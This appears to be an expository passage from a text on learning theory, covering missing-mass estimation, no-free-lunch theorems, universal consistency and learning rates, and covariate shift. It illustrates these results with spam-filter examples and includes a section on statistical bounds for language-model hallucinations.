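*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, with m examples, the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/m and 0.617/m. For 1,000 examples, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.025. No other estimator can do much better, because none can guarantee a mean squared error below 1/(4m), which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.016 for 1,000 examples.

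An absolute error of 0.025 is small when the missing mass is 0.30, but too large to distinguish 0.001 from 0.002. If every kind of message in the sample occurs at least twice, the estimate is 0, even though the mailbox may still receive kinds that the sample missed. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator guarantees, for every distribution, that the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the sample grows. Such a guarantee requires assumptions about how the inputs' probabilities decrease.

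### Errors on unseen inputs

Wolpert's theorems use a definition of error that, unlike the ordinary one, excludes inputs already in the sample. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005) proved that the two kinds of error differ by at most the *coverage* of the sample, which is the probability that a newly drawn input is already in the sample, or 1 minus the missing mass.

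Counting the repetitions in a sample gives a bound on its coverage. A sample of m examples contains at most m different inputs, so its coverage is at most the total probability of the m most probable inputs. If that total were large, many draws would land among these m inputs, and some would probably coincide. Few repetitions are therefore evidence that the total is small, and so that the coverage is too. With r repetitions, the bound on the coverage is of order √((log(1/δ) + r log m)/m), with probability at least 1 − δ.

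Roos and colleagues computed the bound at 95 percent confidence for data sets from a public repository. A bound at or near 1 is uninformative.

| Data set | Examples | Repetitions | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.65 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 1.00 |

If a predictor for the Abalone data has an ordinary error of 10 percent, its error on unseen inputs is at most about 14 percent. The bound holds for all predictors at once, so it applies however the learner chose its predictor. Any guarantee about ordinary error therefore also gives one about unseen inputs. Roos and colleagues conclude that some writers on no-free-lunch theorems were too pessimistic. For data with many repetitions, they recommend earlier bounds based on the Good-Turing estimate.

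In the same table, a coverage of at most 0.04 means a missing mass of at least 0.96, so with two labels the average error over all labellings is at least 0.48. This is consistent with the earlier reading of the table, which is also correct but assumes a bound on the ordinary error. Such a bound requires restricting the labelling, whereas the 0.48 figure allows every labelling. The suspicion scores discussed earlier may never repeat, in which case the missing mass is 1 at every sample size, yet the learner succeeds because the correct rule is a threshold.

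### Uneven distributions

The worst distributions for the class of all functions make a large set of inputs equally likely, which real data rarely do. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Suppose 10,000 inputs have probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sample has 1,000 examples. The expected missing mass is about 0.41, compared with 0.90 for equal probabilities. If every labelling is allowed, the best learner's worst-case mean error is about 0.2, compared with about 0.45 for equal probabilities.

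Suzuki and Wang measure unevenness by *Rényi entropy*. For a distribution that gives input x the probability D(x), the entropy of order α is

H_α(D) = (1/(1 − α)) × ln Σ D(x)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. At α = 1, where this formula is undefined, its limit is the ordinary Shannon entropy. The exponential of H_α is an effective number of inputs. For N equally likely inputs it is N at every order. For the power law it is 10,000 at α = 0, which counts every possible input, about 4,000 at α = 1/2 and about 740 at α = 1, because higher orders give less weight to rare inputs.

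Their version of the no-free-lunch theorem caps this effective number. For every m₀, every learner and every m up to m₀, there is a distribution whose effective number of inputs is at most 2m₀ at all orders from 0 to 1 and on which the learner fails as in the original theorem.

This extends the result less than it appears to, because the proof uses 2m₀ equally likely inputs, so the bad distribution is still uniform. Capping the effective number at all orders only limits how many inputs can occur, since the effective number is largest at order 0. The theorem doesn't show that any particular non-uniform distribution is bad, whereas half the expected missing mass is the exact worst-case mean error for each one.

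Suzuki and Wang also prove a positive result. If a deterministic learner's output doesn't depend on the order of its examples, the gap between its error on the sample and its true error is probably small once the sample size m is large enough relative to the effective number of inputs at some order below 1. The size of the class doesn't matter. They conclude that the exponential of the Rényi entropy governs the required sample size, since their upper and lower bounds both grow almost in proportion to that exponential.

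However, one condition of the upper bound requires more than 800 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, no matter how low the entropy is. The entropy condition is also hard for a user to check. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a reliable estimate of the Rényi entropy takes at least as much data as their theorem requires for learning, and conclude that their theory can't explain the success of existing large models. By contrast, the Good-Turing estimate can give the missing mass to within a few percentage points from a thousand unlabelled inputs.

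## Why a consistent learner can still fail at any given sample size

Some learners approach the best possible error on every distribution as they get more examples. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, at every sample size, each of these learners still does badly on some distribution, but that distribution can change as the sample grows.

### Universal consistency

The *Bayes error* of a distribution D is the smallest error that any predictor can have on it. If the label is a fixed function of the input, the Bayes error is 0. If every input has the label 1 with probability 0.6, the best predictor always returns 1, and the Bayes error is 0.4.

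Universal consistency requires a learner's error to approach the Bayes error on every D as the sample size m grows. *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) defines it using the mean error over samples of size m. Because error lies between 0 and 1, an equivalent definition requires that, for every ε > 0, the probability that the learner's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than ε tends to 0. The definition covers only new inputs drawn from D, not inputs from a different test distribution.

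Universal consistency also puts no condition on the error at any particular sample size m. A filter that flags every message until it has a billion examples, then switches to a consistent method, is universally consistent. Cesa-Bianchi points out that an inconsistent learner may be preferable in practice, since it can have lower error at small sample sizes.

Charles Stone proved in 1977 that universally consistent learners exist. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, credit him with the first such proof. One of his examples is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new input by majority vote among the k closest inputs in the sample. The rule is consistent if, as the sample size m grows, k grows without limit and k/m tends to 0. The growing k averages out noise in the labels, and the shrinking k/m keeps the neighbours close to the new input.

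If k stays at 1, the rule copies the label of a single neighbour, which is enough when the labels have no noise. But when every label is 1 with probability 0.6, the copied label differs from the new input's label with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the error never falls to 0.4, the lowest any rule can achieve.

Stone's theorem doesn't require the correct labelling to be smooth, even though the k-nearest-neighbour rule relies on nearby inputs having the same label. The reason is easiest to see when k = 1, the inputs lie on a line and there is no noise.

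1. Choose a small η > 0. Some simple labelling, which switches between 0 and 1 only finitely many times, agrees with the correct one except on a set of inputs of probability at most η.
2. The new input falls in this exceptional set with probability at most η.
3. Ties aside, a point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others. The new input and the m sample inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so the new input's neighbour falls in the exceptional set with probability at most 2η.
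4. In all other cases, the rule errs only if the simple labelling switches between the new input and its neighbour. The number of switches is fixed and the neighbour gets closer as m grows, so the probability of this tends to 0.

In the limit the error is at most 3η, and η can be as small as we like. But the number of switches in the simple labelling depends on D and has no upper limit, so for any fixed m, the adversary can choose a labelling that switches far more often than m examples can reveal.

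### Every distribution, every sample size

The memorizing learner gives a numerical example of the same pattern. If the correct label is always 1 and the learner returns 0 for every input missing from its sample, its error equals the missing mass. The table gives its mean error when all inputs are equally likely.

| Number of inputs | m = 1,000 | m = 20,000 | m = 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.00005 | less than 10⁻⁸⁶ |
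| 40,000 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.00005 |
| 800,000 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

Each row of the table is one distribution, and consistency means that the entries in every row tend to 0 as the sample grows. Each column is one sample size, and by the no-free-lunch theorem its entries approach 1 as the domain grows. No sample size therefore gives a uniform guarantee, which would require every entry in its column to be small.

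When no label is noisy, the memorizing learner is consistent on any countable domain, even an infinite one. This is because, for any η > 0, some finite set of inputs has probability at least 1 − η, and a large enough sample will almost certainly contain all of them.

On a continuous domain, where inputs may never repeat, a learner gains nothing from memorizing examples but can still use nearby ones. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* shows that the adversary succeeds there too. The paper studies learners that must minimize one kind of error while keeping others below set limits. It assumes that no single input has positive probability, which rules out the usual construction on 2m isolated inputs.

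The proof therefore divides the line from 0 to 1 into 2m equal intervals, one for each of the isolated inputs, and gives all inputs in an interval the same label. An input's position within its interval carries no information about the label, so the learner does no better than before. The loss in that paper is at least half the ordinary error, so it is at least 1/16 with probability at least 1/7. No single sample size is therefore enough for a learner to come within 1/32 of the best loss with probability 7/8 on every distribution.

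The limits on the other errors have no effect in this construction, because every predictor satisfies them. The paper leaves open whether they create a further obstacle. Its positive results are non-uniform.

For a nearest-neighbour rule, the intervals work much like the isolated inputs in the table. With 2,000 intervals, coin-flip labels and 20,000 examples, each interval contains ten examples on average. The rule errs mainly near the roughly 1,000 places where the label switches, and its total error is about 2.5 percent. With 40,000 intervals and the same 20,000 examples, many intervals contain no example, and the rule labels them using examples from neighbouring intervals, whose labels are independent of theirs.

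### Hallucinations: rare eventually, but when?

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this contrast to language models, treating them as programs that take a text and return a text. An output is a *hallucination* if it is not one of the acceptable answers to the input. Xu and colleagues had proved in 2024, using computability theory, that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

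Suzuki and colleagues accept that result but point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If we number the inputs and give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the inputs after the twentieth have a total probability of less than one in a million.

A memorizing learner is provably enough to make hallucinations rare. Because all finite texts over a finite alphabet can be listed, the missing mass tends to 0 on every fixed distribution as the sample grows, and so does the probability of a hallucination. The proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users' inputs follow the same distribution as the training texts, but it assumes nothing about grammar or meaning.

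This guarantee is not uniform over all distributions, and Suzuki and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to show that no learner has one that is. For every sample size m, some distribution forces a mean hallucination probability of about 1/2. This probability is higher than it would be with only two labels because there are infinitely many possible answers, and it approaches 1 when texts far outnumber examples.

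A uniform guarantee is possible if we know something about the length of the inputs. Suppose at least 99 percent of them have at most ten characters, chosen from 26 letters and the space. The bound of Suzuki and colleagues then gives a sample size of about 2 × 10¹⁹ to keep the hallucination probability below 2 percent with 98 percent confidence. If we know nothing else, no learner can give this guarantee from 10¹⁴ examples, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ such texts and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to samples of up to half that number.

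Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that practical models need this much data. They conclude that a successful model must exploit properties of natural language, and that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than computability. This answers the computability argument well, but the non-uniform theorem gives no reason to expect few hallucinations from any particular amount of data.

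### Can one distribution stay hard?

So far the adversary has needed a new distribution for each sample size, but an inconsistent learner can fail on a single distribution no matter how large the sample. Cesa-Bianchi describes a decision tree, a predictor that repeatedly cuts the domain in two, which always makes the cut that reduces the error most. Nearly all inputs fall in a square with a two-by-two checkerboard of labels, where no single cut reduces the error. The rest fall in a small region where some cut always helps a little. The tree therefore keeps cutting the small region and never cuts the checkerboard, so its error stays near 1/2 however many cuts it makes.

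A universally consistent learner's error converges to the Bayes error on every fixed distribution as the sample grows, but it may do so extremely slowly. Devroye (1982) proved that for any learner and any sequence a₁, a₂, … of positive numbers that tends to 0, there is a single distribution, with a Bayes error strictly between 0 and 1/2, on which the learner's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than aₘ for infinitely many sample sizes m.

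The 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi contains a realizable form of this slow-rate theorem. As Cesa-Bianchi states it, if the sequence aₘ never increases and starts below a certain constant, then for every learner there is a distribution with Bayes error 0 on which the learner's mean error is at least aₘ for every sample size m. The distribution may depend on the learner and the sequence but not on m.

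One such distribution has groups of 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ inputs and so on, each size the square of the one before. The groups have total probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and all inputs within a group are equally likely.

A sample of a million examples almost certainly contains the whole first group, but only about a quarter of one percent of the second. The missing mass is then about 0.50, falling to about 0.25 after ten billion examples and 0.125 after 10²⁰. If coin flips decide the labels, every learner's average error is at least half the missing mass, and halving this lower bound requires roughly squaring the sample size. If the group sizes grow faster, the decline is even slower.

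This doesn't give a single bad labelling, because the labelling that is bad after a million examples may not be bad after ten billion. Antos and Lugosi (1998) supply the missing step in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*. Suppose an error depends on a randomly chosen labelling, and its largest possible value is at most a fixed multiple of its average at every m. Then for some fixed labelling, the error exceeds 99 percent of the average for infinitely many m. In our example, we count only mistakes on inputs missing from the sample. The average error is then half the expected missing mass and the largest possible error is all of it, so the multiple is 2 and the result applies.

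They also show that the conclusion can fail without a condition of this kind. Suppose the possible inputs are the positive whole numbers, exactly one of them is spam, and the learner flags a number only after seeing it labelled as spam. If the spam number has probability p, the mean error is p(1 − p)ᵐ, which falls exponentially in m. If we choose the spam number at random from a suitable distribution, the average error falls only as a power of m. Numbers with probability around 1/m contribute most to this average because the sample often misses them, and these numbers change with m.

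In many lower bounds, the distribution can change with the sample size m. One example is the bound of about (d − 1)/(2em) on the mean error for a class of VC dimension d. Antos and Lugosi ask which of these bounds still hold if the distribution must stay fixed as m grows. Their main example amounts to a filter for k equally busy mailboxes. Each message has a suspicion score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each mailbox has its own unknown threshold. For every learner, there is one fixed set of thresholds for which the mean error is above (1 − ε)k/(2m) for infinitely many m, however small ε is.

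The figure k/(2m) comes from the gaps between scores. Each mailbox supplies about m/k examples, so neighbouring scores are about k/m apart on average. When the threshold lies in one of the two gaps next to a new score, the sample doesn't show which one, and the learner has to guess.

With 50 mailboxes and 10,000 examples, k/(2m) is 0.0025. This class has VC dimension d = k, and Haussler and colleagues found a learner whose mean error on every realizable distribution is at most d/m, which is 0.005 here. Fixing the distribution therefore reduces the error an adversary can force by at most a factor of about two, at infinitely many sample sizes. Antos and Lugosi extend the result to other geometric classes, including half-spaces, balls and certain neural networks, with the number of parameters in place of k.

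Some classes with no uniform guarantee can still be learned quickly on every fixed distribution. One example is the class of all rules on the real line that flag only finitely many inputs as spam, which has infinite VC dimension. A learner that flags only inputs it has seen labelled as spam can err only on the finitely many spam inputs. It misses each one with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is that input's probability and m is the sample size, so its mean error falls exponentially with m on any fixed distribution.

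Guaranteeing a rate at which the error falls requires an assumption about the distribution. Cesa-Bianchi's example is a limit on how quickly the probability of the label 1 can change between nearby inputs. Under this assumption, with q numerical features and m training examples, the excess error typically falls like m^(−1/(q+1)). With ten features, halving the excess error takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many examples.

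### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues determined the best rate for every class of functions in the realizable case. In their definition, a class is learnable at rate R if some learner has, for every realizable D, a mean error of at most C × R(cm) at every m. The positive constants C and c may depend on D. For every class with at least three functions, exactly one of these statements is true:

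- The best rate is exponential, e^(−m).
- The best rate is linear, 1/m.
- The class requires arbitrarily slow rates: whatever rate we name, every learner does worse on some fixed distribution for infinitely many m.

No class has a best rate of 1/√m or 1/m², for instance. An exponential rate can still be useless at a given sample size, because the constants C and c are unknown. The error in every row of the earlier table falls exponentially, like e^(−m/N), yet with 800,000 inputs and 20,000 examples the mean error is 0.98.

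For an example of the exponential rate, suppose a message is spam exactly when it has at least t links, where t is unknown. The learner sets its threshold to the smallest number of links in any spam message in its sample. Let s be the smallest number of links that spam has under D, and let p be the probability of a message with s links. Once the sample contains such a message, the error is 0, so the mean error is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. If all spam has exactly s links, the mean error is p(1 − p)ᵐ, and the adversary can make it about 1/(em) by choosing p = 1/m. The mean error therefore falls exponentially for each fixed distribution, but the worst case over all distributions falls no faster than 1/m.

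If the threshold applies to a real-valued score instead, the best rate is linear. Suppose the scores are spread evenly and the learner puts its threshold midway between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score. The gaps between the true threshold and those two scores shrink like 1/m, and the mean error is about 1/(2m). This matches Antos and Lugosi's bound for a single mailbox.

Both classes of threshold rules have VC dimension 1, so some other property must determine which rate applies. In the following game, an opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces the label. The opponent's goal is to make the learner wrong in every round, and it may announce either label as long as some function in the class agrees with all the labels so far.

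A *Littlestone tree* is a plan for the opponent. Each node contains an input and has one branch for each label, and the labels along every finite path agree with some function in the class. If the tree is infinite, the opponent can contradict the learner forever. With real-valued scores, the opponent can name 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and keep halving the interval indefinitely.

With link counts, this is impossible. If the learner first predicts "legitimate", the opponent can contradict it only by labeling the message "spam". If that message has seven links, only the thresholds from 0 to 7 remain, and the opponent soon runs out of contradictions. Starting with a million links lets the opponent prolong the game, but any starting count leaves only finitely many thresholds. There are therefore trees of every finite depth but no infinite tree.

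Bousquet and colleagues prove that a class without an infinite Littlestone tree is learnable at an exponential rate. For such a class, a suitable strategy in the game makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence. The number of examples it sees before its last mistake varies randomly, so they run the strategy on several batches of the sample and combine the results.

If there is an infinite tree, a random path through it gives a hard distribution. The adversary assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the inputs along the path. A sample of size m typically reaches a depth of about log₂ m. The next input has a probability of order 1/m, and its label is still equally likely to be either of two values, so the average error is of order 1/m. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) shows that, with two or more labels, for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which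 its mean error is at least 1/(33m) for infinitely many m.

Bousquet and colleagues use a *VCL tree*, named after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone, to separate linear from arbitrarily slow rates. Its root contains one input, each node on the second level contains two, each on the third contains three, and so on. Every node has a branch for each possible labelling of its inputs, and again every finite path must agree with a function in the class. A class with an infinite VCL tree requires arbitrarily slow rates. If the class has no infinite VCL tree, the learner can eventually rule out some pattern of labels. The problem then resembles learning a class of finite VC dimension, and the error falls at least as fast as 1/m.

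The table compares four classes. In the third, the inputs form separate groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each rule flags inputs from only one group.

| Class | VC dimension | Worst case over all distributions | Best rate on fixed distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the number of links | 1 | order 1/m | exponential |
| Thresholds on a real-valued score | 1 | order 1/m | 1/m |
| Rules that flag inputs from one finite group | infinite | does not tend to 0 | exponential |
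| All functions on an infinite domain | infinite | does not tend to 0 | arbitrarily slow |

Good rates on fixed distributions also require a more careful choice of learner. For a uniform guarantee, any learner that returns a function in the class that fits the sample is close to optimal. Bousquet and colleagues show that on a fixed distribution such a learner can be arbitrarily slow, even in some classes where exponential rates are possible.

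Suppose the learner is using the third class in the table, inputs follow the earlier distribution on groups of 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and more inputs, and no message is spam. A learner could find the smallest group whose inputs it has mostly not seen and flag every unseen input in that group. It would fit every sample perfectly and return a rule from the class, but its error would be about 0.25 after a million examples and 0.125 after ten billion. A learner that flags only inputs it has seen labelled as spam makes no mistakes on this distribution, even without any examples.

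*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the same three rates are the only ones possible when the number of labels is bounded. Bousquet and colleagues expect similar results for noisy labels but leave that case to future work.

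## What changes when the test distribution differs

In the version of the no-free-lunch theorem that Sutherland proves, as in the textbook's, the m examples and the new input that tests the predictor all come from the same distribution D. The theorem is therefore about failure without distribution shift, such as a filter that fails on new messages from the mailbox that supplied its examples.

### From a bad distribution to a bad shift

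Every learner has a distribution on which it errs badly, but it does not follow that this filter, which a learner produced, errs badly on some other mailbox.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The theorem shows only that the learner would build a bad filter for that mailbox if it trained on the mailbox's own messages. The filter in the conclusion was trained on different messages, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

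For nearly any filter, however it was trained, there is a test distribution Q on which it does badly. If the filter mislabels even one possible message, its error is 1 on a mailbox that receives only that message. This is true even of a filter that is wrong on one message in a billion, so the existence of a bad Q tells us very little about the filter.

A filter that is right on every possible input, however, has error 0 under every covariate shift, and a learner can return such a filter. If the eight kinds of message from the first example are equally common, 100 examples include all eight with probability above 0.9999, and the memorizing filter is then right on every input. Yet on any domain of more than 200 inputs, the same learner has a bad distribution at 100 examples.

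A useful argument needs two more premises. The first is that Q gives substantial weight to inputs that the predictor gets wrong because the sample from P doesn't determine their labels. The second is that the filter's users encounter such a Q in practice, which is an empirical claim that no theorem can prove.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, distinguish between learning problems on which a learner generalizes poorly and out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails. These failures have different remedies. If a mail filter fails at the public enquiries address because it learned from internal mail, it may do well once it learns from enquiries. On a hard learning problem, the examples already come from the test distribution, so the learner needs more of them or a better inductive bias.

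### Inputs that never occur in training

Suppose some messages contain a QR code instead of a link. They all have the same correct label, but the filter's designer doesn't know what it is. These messages make up 30 percent of the mail at the enquiries address (distribution Q) and never occur in the internal mailbox (distribution P).

Two labellings can agree on every message except the QR messages, which are spam under one and legitimate under the other. Samples from P look the same under both, so the pairing argument from the no-free-lunch proof applies. The learner's mean errors under Q for the two labellings add up to at least 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more.

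The argument holds at every sample size, so universal consistency gives no protection. The adversary can also keep P, Q and the two labellings fixed as m grows, whereas in the no-free-lunch theorem the bad distribution may have to change. At every sample size at least one of the two labellings forces a mean error of 0.15, so one of them must do so at infinitely many sample sizes.

Knowing P and Q exactly wouldn't help the learner. Unlabelled mail from the enquiries address would show how common QR messages are, but not whether they are spam.

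Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, credit Shai Ben-David with observing that learning can be impossible when the training distribution P and the test distribution Q have no inputs in common. If Q gives weight q to inputs that P never produces, and every labelling of those inputs is possible, then any learner has a mean error of at least q/2 for some labelling.

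A restricted class of functions can help a learner label inputs unlike any in its sample. Suppose the correct rule is a threshold of 0.5 on the suspicion score, and internal mail has scores from 0.2 to 0.8. A learner that has located the threshold will correctly label messages with scores of 0.1 and 0.95, although it has never seen any like them. But if all internal mail is legitimate and scores below 0.4, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.4 up, so the learner can't determine the labels of messages with higher scores. Even in the first example, the learner assumes that a threshold rule is correct outside the range of internal scores, which it can't confirm from internal mail.

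### Inputs that are merely rare

Now suppose QR messages do reach the internal mailbox, but make up only 1 in 100,000 of its messages. A sample of 100,000 messages contains none of them with probability 0.37, and a sample of 1,000,000 with probability 0.00005. When the sample contains none, the error under Q, averaged over the two possible labels, is again 0.15.

The table gives the mean error under Q, averaged over the two labels, for a learner that makes no mistakes on other messages and labels all QR messages correctly once its sample contains one.

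| Probability of QR messages under P | m = 100,000 | m = 1,000,000 | m = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.055 | 0.000007 | less than 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.0000001 | 0.149 | 0.136 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For any positive probability in the first column, the error under Q tends to 0 as the sample grows. More generally, suppose that the labels follow a fixed function and that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q (Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). If a learner's error under P tends to 0, then its error under Q does too.

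The proof first shows that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any event with probability below δ under P has probability below ε under Q. Suppose this were false for some ε. Then for each positive integer k there would be an event Aₖ with P(Aₖ) < 2⁻ᵏ and Q(Aₖ) ≥ ε. Let A be the set of inputs that belong to infinitely many of these events.

- For every n, A lies inside the union of Aₙ, Aₙ₊₁ and all later events. That union has probability at most 2¹⁻ⁿ under P, so P(A) = 0.
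- Each of these unions has probability at least ε under Q, and they shrink to A as n grows, so Q(A) ≥ ε.

This contradicts the assumption. Now take the event to be the set of inputs that the predictor mislabels. Its probability under P is the error under P, which falls below δ with probability tending to 1 as m grows. Whenever the error under P is below δ, the error under Q is below ε.

The proof gives no rate, because δ depends on P and Q and can be as small as we like. A learner that improves very quickly under P may improve extremely slowly under Q. For example, suppose the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Q gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose P gives the second input probability 10⁻⁴, the third 10⁻⁸, the fourth 10⁻¹⁶ and so on, each the square of the one before, and gives the first input the remaining probability.

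A million examples from P almost certainly include the first two inputs and probably miss all the others. If coin flips decide the labels, a memorizing learner's average error is then about 5 × 10⁻⁹ under P but about 0.125 under Q. After ten billion examples, the error under P is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the error under Q has halved. Each further halving of the error under Q requires roughly squaring the sample size, as with the groups of inputs in the slow-rate example, although here the learner's error on its own distribution is very small.

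### When the density ratio is bounded

A rate becomes available if we know a *density ratio bound* B, a number such that no event is more than B times as probable under Q as under P. Applied to the set of inputs that a predictor mislabels, the definition gives

error under Q ≤ B × error under P.

The inequality holds for every predictor, however the learner arrived at it. Pagnoni and colleagues use it to prove that any efficiently PAC learnable class remains efficiently learnable under covariate shift, with the required resources growing polynomially in B. To reach an error of ε under Q, the learner aims for an error of ε/B under P. The required sample size again suffices for every pair P and Q that satisfies the bound.

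Guaranteeing a low error under Q can take many more examples than guaranteeing it under P. The QR messages have probability 0.00001 under P and 0.3 under Q, so B is at least 30,000. To guarantee an error of 1 percent under Q, the learner then needs an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ under P. If the class has VC dimension d = 50 and the learner's mean error under P is at most d/m, it needs 5,000 examples to guarantee a mean error of 1 percent under P and 150 million to guarantee it under Q.

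The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the predictor's mistakes fall where Q exceeds P by the full factor B. This happened in the earlier example of a filter that ignores the sender, where the filter's error grew by a factor of 40. But if the QR messages are known to be the only difficulty, about 460,000 examples are enough to reduce the chance of missing them to 1 percent.

The sample from P doesn't reveal B. Determining B requires knowledge of Q, and how much unlabelled test inputs help depends on what else one assumes about the shift.

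The inequality bounds the error itself, not the excess over the best function in the class, which matters when every function in the class makes some errors. Suppose a learner may use only the counting rules, but a message is spam exactly when it has a link and mentions money. The rule "at least two signs" wrongly flags strangers' messages that have just one of those two signs, and "all three signs" wrongly passes messages from known senders that have both.

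| | Internal mail (P) | Enquiries (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' messages with exactly one of the two signs | 1% | 40% |
| Known senders' messages with both signs | 10% | 5% |
| Error of "at least two signs" | 1% | 40% |
| Error of "all three signs" | 10% | 5% |

With enough internal mail, a learner that seeks the best counting rule under P will settle on "at least two signs". It will then err on 40 percent of enquiries no matter how many more internal messages it receives, although another rule in its class errs on only 5 percent. In the realizable case, a learner that is consistent under P is also consistent under Q, because the same function is best under both distributions.

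### Off-training-set error

Before distribution shift became a common subject in learning theory, Wolpert was already judging learners only on inputs missing from their samples. If S is the set of inputs in the sample and D(x) is the probability of input x, this *off-training-set error* equals

(1/M) × Σ D(x), summed over the mislabelled inputs x outside S,

where M is the missing mass.

The off-training-set error is the error under a test distribution that gives inputs in the sample probability 0 and multiplies the probability of every other input by 1/M, where M is the missing mass. Unlike the enquiries address, this distribution changes with the sample. Once the sample is fixed, the density-ratio inequality applies with B = 1/M, so the off-training-set error is at most the ordinary error divided by M.

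For the Abalone data, the missing mass is at least 0.96 with high confidence, so an ordinary error of 10 percent means an error of at most 10.4 percent on unseen inputs. This bound is tighter than the 14 percent from adding the coverage to the ordinary error.

The inequality is weak when the missing mass is small. If M is 0.001 and the ordinary error is 0.0005, the predictor may be wrong on half of all unseen inputs. This helps explain Wolpert's (1996) claim, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, that few mistakes on the sample, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together imply a small off-training-set error. They do imply a small ordinary error with high probability, but the ordinary error also counts inputs that the learner has already seen.

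Wolpert uses the same error to compare learners. Cross-validation sets aside part of the sample and chooses the method that does best on it, while "anti-cross-validation" chooses the method that does worst. He shows that, loosely speaking, cross-validation has the lower expected off-training-set error on as many labellings as anti-cross-validation does.

In *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, a note he wrote in 1999, Baxter (2019) objects that results like Wolpert's theorem have little to do with machine learning. The theorem requires the test distribution Q to give probability 0 to every input in the sample. If Q is fixed in advance and must meet this requirement for every possible sample, it must give probability 0 to every input that the training distribution P can produce. This is like trying to teach a program to recognize faces by showing it handwritten characters.

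The derivation is correct for a fixed test distribution, and it places Wolpert's theorem among the results on inputs that never occur in training. Baxter also considers a test distribution that varies with the sample, but rejects it as too demanding because it would let an adversary choose the test after seeing the examples. Wolpert's basic definition, however, only measures how well the predictor does on new inputs, without letting an adversary choose them.

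His conclusion that some overlap between P and Q is enough to avoid the negative results is harder to accept. He argues that they don't apply even to very large domains, where training and test inputs almost never coincide, because a coincidence is still possible. If P and Q are both uniform over the 2⁶⁴ black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, and the sample has a million examples, the overlap is complete but the missing mass differs from 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Averaged over all labellings, every learner's ordinary error is therefore at least 1/2 minus about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. On a domain this large, overlap only rules out an average of exactly 1/2. A sample that covers most of Q would help, as would a restriction on the labelling.

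### Sources that keep changing

So far the distribution has changed only once, from P to Q. In a real mailbox, it may change continually, and messages may depend on earlier ones. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, drops every assumption about how the inputs arise and asks which sources permit learning at all.

In one setting, a fixed function labels an endless sequence of inputs. The learner sees the labels of the first n inputs and is judged by its average error on all later ones. It is universally consistent for a source of inputs if this error tends to 0 as n grows, whatever the labelling function.

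For any set A of inputs, let μ(A) be the long-run fraction of the sequence that falls in A. If the fraction does not converge, μ(A) is the largest value it keeps coming arbitrarily close to. Hanneke's condition is that the expected value of μ(Aₖ) tends to 0 as k grows, for every sequence of sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … in which each set is contained in the one before and no input belongs to all of them. He proves that a universally consistent learner exists for a source exactly when the source meets this condition.

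Equivalently, for any division of the domain into countably many pieces, the long-run fraction of inputs that fall in pieces containing none of the first n inputs must tend to 0 as n grows. This fraction is a long-run version of the missing mass. The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the no-free-lunch proof. If the fraction does not tend to 0, each piece can be labeled by a coin flip, and the learner is wrong half the time on pieces it has never seen.

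Independent draws from a fixed distribution meet the condition. A source that alternates between two inputs in runs, each twice as long as everything before it, also meets it, even though the frequency of each input never settles. A source that produces 1, 2, 3 and so on without repeating fails it. If Aₖ contains all numbers from k up, the sequence eventually stays in Aₖ, so μ(Aₖ) is 1 for every k.

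Some learners that are consistent for independent draws fail on other sources where learning is possible. Hanneke constructs a source on which the nearest-neighbour rule fails in this way. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, generated in ever longer epochs. In each epoch, one half of the interval gets many random points and the other half gets relatively few points on a fine, regular grid. The halves swap roles in the next epoch. Grid points have one label, and all other points have the opposite label.

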